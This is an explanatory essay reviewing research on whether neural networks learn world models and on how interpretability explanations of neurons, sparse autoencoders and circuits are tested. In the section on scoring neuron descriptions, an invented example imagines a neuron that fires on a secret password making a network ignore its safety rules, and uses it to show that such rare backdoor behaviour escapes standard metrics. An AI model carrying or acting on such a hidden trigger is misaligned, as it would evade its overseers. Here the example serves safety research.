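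### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on a planet's state. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a broader test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize in some ways rather than others when it has little data. The probe has five steps:

1. Choose the world model to test for, and work out the true state behind each input. For orbits, the state consists of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses.
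2. Make up 100 small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. For orbits, each output is a random weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Have all 100 copies predict the outputs for the same new inputs.
5. Check whether the copies give similar outputs for similar states and different outputs for different states, using a simple learner that has the true state as the standard.

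The orbit network did badly. It often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for nearly identical ones.

The researchers also tested networks that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Here the state is the board, and each dataset assigns 0 or 1 to every board at random. Two games can reach the same board by different moves, and a network that relies on the board should give both games the same output. After training on 20 million games, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. But on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, it scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, while a transformer with no training on games scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained network scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84.

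The networks seem to track legal moves better than boards. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, they often produced boards that had errors but still allowed exactly the right moves. In all five types of network tested, two different boards were more likely to get the same output if they allowed the same moves. This makes sense, since a network can predict legal moves without distinguishing such boards.

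Training on games did teach the transformer something about the board. After further training on many examples, it identified which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a network not first trained on games. The probe tests only for a world model that researchers have specified, so if a network fails, they still have to work out what it uses instead.

### Kepler from a long record, Newton from a short one

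*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens started with random internal codes, so neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, the codes formed only a rough map of space, with an R² of about 0.86. Without an accurate map, a network can't reliably calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

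Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead. At first, small errors grew quickly when the network used its own predictions as inputs for later ones. Adding noise to the past positions during training made the network much more robust. They then varied the context, the number of past positions the network can use, and used linear probes to find out what each network represented. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, fitted to match a chosen quantity.

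| | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the force (Newton) | **0.999** | about 0.9 |
| R² for the shape of the ellipse (Kepler) | about 0.9 | **0.998** |
| Error at long horizons | higher | **lower** |

Anyone who chose between these networks by their long-range forecasts would choose Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces.

Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law here, because they give the planet's location and velocity, and every simulated sun had the same mass. But a forecast from two positions is very sensitive to errors in them. For a simpler example, suppose that an object moves in a straight line at constant speed, and that each recorded position has an independent error with standard deviation σ. Someone who extends the line through the last two positions by h steps gets a forecast with this typical error:

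error from two positions = σ × √((h + 1)² + h²)

Fifty steps ahead, the error is 71σ. If the forecaster instead fits a line to the last 100 positions, the error is only 0.36σ, because the errors in the individual positions mostly cancel out. Liu and colleagues likewise say the long-context network does better because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise.

The result isn't evidence against Newton's law, which implies an exactly elliptical orbit when there is one planet and one sun. A forecaster who knew the law could estimate the planet's location and velocity from all 100 positions, and would then resist noise just as well. The short-context network is a grade 3 model, a close approximation to the true law, and it had too little data for each forecast.

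Liu and colleagues speculate, without testing it, that Newton's approach would do better in situations unlike the training data. This is plausible in some cases. If a collision changed a planet's velocity, the short-context network could forecast the new orbit after only two new positions, while the long-context network's inputs would still include positions from the old ellipse for almost 100 steps. The "no change" forecast recovers quickly after a location shift for a similar reason. Both networks would probably fail if there were a second sun, since each learned from orbits around a single sun.

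The two studies also measured different things. A linear probe can show that a network's activity contains the force, but only the inductive bias probe tests whether the network would use it when learning a new task.

### Better predictions without better control

In model-based reinforcement learning, an AI system learns from experience a world model that predicts what its actions will do, then uses it to plan actions that earn the most reward. Developers usually train the model to predict the next state accurately, although they want the system to earn reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this gap "objective mismatch" in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

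One study trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. When the models were scored on recordings of expert control, those with better log scores tended to yield more reward when used for control. When they were scored on data covering a wide range of states, including many a good controller would never enter, there was no clear relationship between log score and reward.

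Lambert and colleagues also tried to make one of the cart models control badly without hurting its predictions. They changed only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, and heavily penalized any change that worsened the log score. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the log score slightly improved. The two models' plans looked alike except at one moment, where a small change in the model led to a very different action. The result shows that a good predictive score doesn't guarantee good control, but it doesn't show how often a model with a good score controls badly, because the researchers searched for this failure.

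Some newer world models predict a compressed summary of the next image instead of the image itself. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) continued training one of these models, LeWorldModel, and tested it after each round. When the task was to push a block to a target, the first extra round cut one-step prediction error by 32% and raised the success rate from 90.0% to 94.4%. Four more rounds cut the error by another 11%, but the success rate rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Across the 15 versions saved from the first round onwards, the correlation between error and success rate was −0.01. In TwoRoom, a simpler navigation task, extra training cut the error by 93% with no detectable gain in success rate.

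The block task left room for improvement. When the block started in a position that was rare in the training data, the original model succeeded only 80% of the time, and even then success stopped improving after the first round. But each test used 50 goals, and Cheung and He acknowledge that it could not detect differences smaller than about four to seven points, so the later rounds might have brought a small benefit. The gain from the first round also suggests that accuracy matters up to a point.

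Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, independently rebuilt LeWorldModel and compared three versions on TwoRoom whose one-step prediction errors differed by up to sevenfold. For goals 25 frames ahead, the more accurate versions succeeded more often. For goals 100 frames ahead, the least accurate version reached 80% of them, while the other two reached 14% and 26%. Singh trained each version only once, and the three also differed in how many past frames they used, so accuracy may not explain the results.

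Researchers have found a similar problem in world models that generate video. *World-in-World* (2025) reports that realistic images do not guarantee success at a task, and that how well actions control the model matters more. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that ranking these models by image quality repeats the objective mismatch.

### Getting only the values right

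One response to objective mismatch is to train the model on what the planner needs. Many planners work with values. The value of a state is the total reward that the system can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. A planner calculates values by repeating this update, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

value of a state = expected (reward + γ × value of the next state)

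*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent if they produce the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of value functions and policies. A value function gives a value to every state, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Bellman update recalculates a state's value as the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

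Suppose a robot's wheels slip, so that it enters the left or right corridor with equal probability, and each corridor is worth 10. A model in which the robot always goes left is wrong about the corridor half the time, but it gives the correct expected value of 10. If the robot's target is then moved so that the left corridor is worth 0 and the right one 20, the true expected value is still 10, but the model gives 0.

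Each additional value function or policy can rule out more false models. For a system with S states and A actions, Grimm and colleagues show that m policies and k value functions leave at most this many numbers in the model undetermined:

S × (S × A − m × k)

With 20 states and 5 actions, a complete table of what each action leads to has 1,900 free numbers. If none of the policies or value functions is redundant, five policies and ten value functions leave at most 1,000 of those numbers undetermined, and five policies and 20 value functions leave only the true model.

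Value equivalence is most useful when a model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that training such a model for the best log score can fail to find a version that gives exactly the right values. In their experiments on small tasks, training for values led to better decisions than training for the log score, especially when the models were most restricted. They argue that the same principle underlies MuZero, the DeepMind system that mastered Go and chess without knowing the rules in advance.

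When the true model is random, training a model to predict values can favor a false one. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. A common method draws one next state from the model, compares its value with that of the real next state, and squares the difference. The true model matches half the time and misses by 10 half the time, so its average squared error is 50. A false model that always predicts a state worth 5 has an error of only 25. The true model's error is larger because its random draw adds variance, which is also why a single run of the true population model predicted worse than the average.

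Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that a family of training methods, including MuZero's, has this problem with random models. Their correction draws several states from the model and subtracts the variance of those states' values. Both models in the example then have an error of 25, so the false one no longer has an advantage. They also prove that a model without randomness can be enough to get one-step values right, although random models still did better in some of their experiments.

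Recent robotics research is divided on how much a model should predict. *VPFlow* (2026) uses value equivalence to plan with imperfect models, requiring only that a predicted state have the right value. In *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026), however, the version of the robot model that predicted only values was the fastest but predicted them less accurately. Predicting what will happen may therefore help a network learn values, even if the planner uses only the values.

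### The case that capable agents must have world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that a sufficiently general agent can't avoid learning how its environment works. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each made up of as many as n steps. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, it achieves every goal at least 90% as often as the best agent would. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. The theorem says that anyone who can observe the agent's choices for enough goals can work out P to within:

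error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses choices between two incompatible goals. For example, a researcher could have an agent pull a lever 100 times and choose in advance whether its goal is for a door to open at most 30 times or more than 30 times. A capable agent will choose the likelier goal. By changing the cutoff, the researcher can find where the agent's choice switches. If it switches at about 30, each pull opens the door with a probability of about 0.3.

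With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of 50 steps and 0.03 for goals of 500. At 500 steps, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must encode P to within 0.10. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the possible error at 50 steps and δ = 0.1 is 0.02, twice P, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

The theorem assumes a finite environment whose rules never change, in which the agent can see the full state and reach any state from any other. It also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, choose at random, or are less general.

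Real agents may achieve some goals reliably and fail completely at others, in which case the error bound guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues trained such agents in a tiny simulated environment, with 20 states and 5 actions, and could still recover the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem doesn't conflict with the orbit and Othello results, because those networks had learned only to predict what comes next. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to bring about an immediate result, even perfect choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities, because the agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work. Value equivalence leads to a similar conclusion, since many false models fit a few value functions, but adding enough value functions rules out all but the true model.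 *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), which tries to recover an agent's world model from the values it gives to actions, also finds that agents trained on diverse rewards implicitly encode the environment's dynamics. Success on a wide range of tasks is therefore better evidence of a world model than high accuracy on one.

"Contain" here means only that an observer could extract the probabilities from the agent's choices. The theorem does not prove that the agent uses them to plan. A table of probabilities can also leave the causes open. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on in the same step. The probabilities are the same whether the lamp triggers the fan or the fan triggers the lamp, and an agent can achieve any goal in that room without knowing which. But if someone disconnected the lamp, the agent would need to know which triggers which to predict whether the fan would still come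 on. In a separate 2024 theorem, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of such changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it.

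## Choosing between explanations of a neural network

Richens and colleagues could work out an agent's probabilities from its choices, without looking inside its network. Interpretability researchers look inside a network to find out how it produces its outputs. They propose interpretability hypotheses, which are claims about what a network, or a part of it, computes. For example, a hypothesis might be that a certain neuron detects the names of months. A neuron is a unit that calculates one number, its activation, for each token the network reads, and it "fires" when that number is far from zero.

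Running a copy of a network predicts its outputs exactly, so the network is a grade 1 model of itself. But nobody can understand billions of weights by reading them, so a useful hypothesis has to simplify, which makes it grade 3 at best. Where researchers disagree about which parts of a network are meaningful, their hypotheses are grade 4. Researchers mostly choose between hypotheses by fit, meaning how well each one predicts the network's activations or reproduces its outputs.

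### Predicting a neuron's activity from a description

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the writing and scoring of explanations for single neurons. A language model reads passages that make a neuron fire and describes what the neuron responds to. A language model then uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the score depends on the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use a test called fuzzing, which takes less. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. A language model is given passages with some tokens marked, and uses the description to judge whether those tokens are the ones that make the neuron fire.

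A correlation over ordinary text depends mostly on common inputs. Suppose a neuron fires weakly on the names of months and ten times as strongly on a secret password that makes the network ignore its safety rules. The table shows a test on a million words.

| Words | Times in the test | Real activation | Vague description: "words about time" | Exact description: "the password" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
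| Names of months | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Other words about time | 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The password | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Everything else | 984,990 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation with real activation** | | | **0.78** | 0.30 |

The vague description is wrong about a third of the words it covers and misses the password. The exact description is right every time the password appears, and a safety researcher would much prefer it. The exact description scores worse because it leaves out the months, which are a thousand times as common as the password. Adding the password to the vague description would raise its correlation only to 0.83, and wouldn't raise it at all on a test text without the password.

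The numbers are invented, but real neurons can have rare second uses. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado mode". *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate what models do in unexpected situations. Ordinary text contains few such situations, so researchers need to test descriptions separately on unusual prompts.

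### Rebuilding activity from sparse features

For several years most researchers thought single neurons were the wrong thing to describe. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. In the best-known example, a neuron in an image network responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

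A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate those concepts. Researchers train it to rebuild the activity of one layer from a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which may be active at once. They hope each feature will stand for a single concept. Heap and colleagues mostly used 64 times as many features as the layer's activity had dimensions, and allowed 32 to be active on each token.

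To test the features, researchers replace the layer's real activity with the rebuilt version and measure how much worse the network predicts text. They compare the damage with what happens when they replace the activity with zeros:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with rebuilt activity) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose a network's loss, an average log score, is 3.0 originally, 12.0 when one layer's activity is replaced with zeros, and 3.2 when it is replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder has recovered 8.8/9.0, or 98%, of the loss added by the zeros, but the network's perplexity has still risen from 20 to 25. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a language model predict as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The researcher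 Leo Gao agreed in a reply that the comparison with zeros gives misleadingly large numbers. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that converting a loss into computing power is difficult, so the size of the estimate is uncertain. But zeros are clearly a weak baseline, since a network with one layer's activity wiped out can hardly predict anything.

### Good scores on random networks

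Heap and colleagues tested whether high scores show that a network has learned anything. They took Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They then trained autoencoders on both the trained and the random networks, and had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder.

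In the largest network, the fuzzing scores for the random and trained versions were similar. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each token's input with fresh noise every time the token appeared. In the smallest networks, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Loss recovered could not separate the two kinds of network, because a random network predicts text very badly whether or not its activity is altered.

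A random network can get good scores because its activity still depends on which token of real text it has just read. A feature that fires only on the token "cat" is easy to describe and predict, even though the network has learned nothing about cats. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas, while most features in the random networks stayed tied to one token or a few.

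So the features differed, but the standard scores did not reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained networks, and they cite earlier work in which description scores did distinguish trained single-layer language models from random ones. A description score is more informative when researchers report it next to the score for a randomised copy of the same network, just as a forecast's error is more informative next to the error of a "no change" forecast.

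### Features and simple classifiers

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether autoencoder features help with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on a front page. The researchers trained classifiers on a language model's internal activity, using either the raw activations or the autoencoder's features. For each task, they picked the classifier that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They did this once with the feature-based classifiers among the options and once without them.

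With plenty of balanced data, a feature-based classifier was selected in 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option made average results slightly worse. Having the option did not improve average results when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared a feature-based classifier directly with logistic regression, a standard simple method, and logistic regression did better on average both on mislabelled data and on text unlike the training text.

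Two other results from 2025 favoured simpler methods. In AxBench, a set of tests by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, prompting a language model steered its behaviour better than changing its autoencoder features did. The difference between average activations with and without a concept was also better at detecting the concept than those features were. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple classifiers on raw activations detected harmful requests better than feature-based ones, and gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

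These results don't show that the features are unreal. Kantamneni and colleagues trained the simple classifiers on the exact question being tested, whereas the autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct activity. It may lose details needed to answer the question, even if every feature it finds represents something the network uses. The network may also have no concept of a front-page headline. Neurons are a useful comparison because they are certainly parts of the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons to detect harmful text without training a classifier. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

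Kantamneni and colleagues expected features that matched the network's concepts to help most when labelled examples were scarce, but the autoencoders' features didn't help. That is still a reason to doubt that the autoencoders had found a good set of features, though a weaker reason to doubt any particular one. To spot the phrase "living room" in one task, the classifier used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. When the researchers changed the language of the text, the living-room feature alone did slightly better than all eight together.

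### Are single neurons the right unit after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that most neurons are understandable without an autoencoder. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the 2023 OpenAI project, which Cammarata started, only 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

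Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages. Cammarata thinks most such mixtures come from a neuron extending its original job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call those inputs unrelated.

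A month later, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron in a transformer adds a fixed pattern, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, a running total that later layers read. One neuron fires for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

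That figure can't confirm Cammarata's, because the John neuron has one function when judged by its output but at least two when judged by its inputs. Some of the rise from 1.7% to 90% may also come from measuring something different, since the 2023 project scored descriptions by how well they predicted activations.

Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, put written descriptions of neurons to harder tests in another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison because most of it has nothing to do with the description, and passages that nearly match would be a better one. More impressively, text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly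 than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues also switched off neurons and substituted activity simulated from the descriptions. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage.

A network can have understandable neurons and still be hard to understand. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92% of expert activations to zero on each token, and the network's loss rose by only 2.9%. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and counted the neurons each one needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 38% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These results are compatible with each neuron having one job, but they mean that a complete account of how a large model handles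 a single token would have to include a very large number of neurons.

Some positions fall in between. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, which weakens one practical reason for preferring the features.

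Several experiments could distinguish between the views. If superposition packs concepts together wherever they fit, the same network retrained from different random weights should combine different concepts in its neurons. If each neuron starts with one idea and adds related ones, related groupings should recur, and researchers should see the additions appear during training. Testing the 90% figure would require judges to label neurons without knowing whether they come from a trained or randomised network, with rules for weak activations fixed in advance. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of that claim. Researchers could also allow each side the same number of units (neurons or features), switch off part of the network, and compare how well each side predicts its behaviour on unusual inputs.

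### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A description of one neuron covers a tiny part of what a network does. A circuit is a set of neurons and connections that is supposed to carry out a whole task, such as working out which name completes a sentence. Researchers run the circuit without the rest of the network and count disagreements:

circuit error = share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different outputs

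In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network can get a perfect score. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 with no error. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical step, such as "A and B", and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

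As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search for the larger networks left out many circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation, and preferring the simplest circuit didn't narrow the choice to one.

Part of the reason is that XOR has only four combinations of inputs, apart from a little added noise, so many different mechanisms can get them all right. Networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer valid explanations, up to about four functions, which suggests that a richer task narrows the choice. But Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They don't know how far the problem extends to large language models, where nobody can list all the circuits.

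Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if people only want to predict or control the network. Classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. The pragmatic standard suits some current work. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to decompose networks fully towards research that could help safety work within 18 months. But two circuits that give the same output on every tested input may differ on an untested one, and a safety researcher who relies on the wrong circuit will then mispredict the network's behaviour.

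### Copying, rerunning and changing a network

Interpretability researchers have a great advantage over economists and weather forecasters. With access to a network's weights, they can run the network on the same input as often as needed and change any neuron, whereas an economist can't rerun 2008 with a different interest rate and a forecaster can't remove a mountain range. They also know the network's state exactly, so they can't blame a failed prediction on bad measurements. A hypothesis about a mechanism implies what each change should do, so researchers can test it much more strictly than by checking whether it matches ordinary outputs.

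One common test copies activity from one run into another. Two ways of computing XOR show how it works:

1. Check whether either input is on and whether both are on. Output 1 if the first is true and the second is false.
2. Check whether only A is on and whether only B is on. Output 1 if either is true.

Suppose a researcher thinks the network uses the first method and that certain neurons encode whether both inputs are on. To test this, the researcher runs the network with both inputs on, but replaces those neurons' activity with their activity from a run with only A on. Under the first method, "both on" becomes false while "either on" stays true, so the output should change from 0 to 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the output the hypothesis predicts.

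In the small XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate methods and found 159 different assignments of steps to neurons that passed every swap. These included assignments for both methods, so passing every swap didn't show which method the network used.

Interventions can mislead in other ways. Shone and Dunlap report that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, so if switching off one neuron has no effect, that doesn't prove the neuron was uninvolved. A swap can also put the network into a state that no real input produces. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that this may activate normally dormant pathways, so the output changes as predicted even though the network ordinarily works differently. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation can still be useful for predicting and manipulating the network. That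 is a fair defence if manipulation is the goal, but it doesn't show that the test identifies the network's ordinary mechanism.

### A codebook that fits any method

To run a swap, researchers need a map between the network's activity and the steps in their hypothesis. The simplest map assigns each step to particular neurons. A linear map uses weighted sums of neurons, much like the probes used to find forces in the orbit networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated, then any network matches any algorithm perfectly under fairly mild assumptions. One of these assumptions is that different inputs produce different internal activity.

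A tiny example conveys the idea. Suppose a network computes XOR with one neuron:

activation = 0.2 + 0.5 × A + 0.3 × B

Its output is 1 if the activation is between 0.4 and 0.8, and 0 otherwise. This network adds up its inputs and checks whether the total is in the middle range, so it uses neither of the two methods above. But a flexible map can serve as a codebook for each method:

| Activation | Inputs that produce it | Output | Method 1: either on? both on? | Method 2: only A? only B? |
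|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 0 | no, yes | – |
| 0.2 | Neither on | 0 | no, no | no, no |
| 0.5 | Only B on | 1 | yes, no | no, yes |
| 0.6 | None | 1 | – | yes, yes |
| 0.7 | Only A on | 1 | yes, no | yes, no |
| 1.0 | Both on | 0 | yes, yes | no, no |

To change "both on" from yes to no under the first method, the researcher looks up "yes, no" and sets the neuron to 0.5, and the output becomes 1, as predicted. Some swaps require combinations that no input produces, such as "only A" and "only B" both being true, and the codebook assigns those to spare activations that happen to give the right output. Both methods pass every swap because the codebook performs the computation that the network was supposed to perform.

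The same thing happened in real networks. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Using flexible maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do it either.

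Allowing only linear maps prevents this, but it could miss a real mechanism because there is strong evidence that networks store some concepts nonlinearly. Allowing more complicated maps, however, could lead researchers to find a mechanism that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be, but they found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on. Researchers can therefore try the same maps, from simple to complicated, on the trained network and on a randomised copy. If an algorithm fits the trained network with a much simpler map than the randomised copy needs, that is some evidence that the network learned the algorithm during training.
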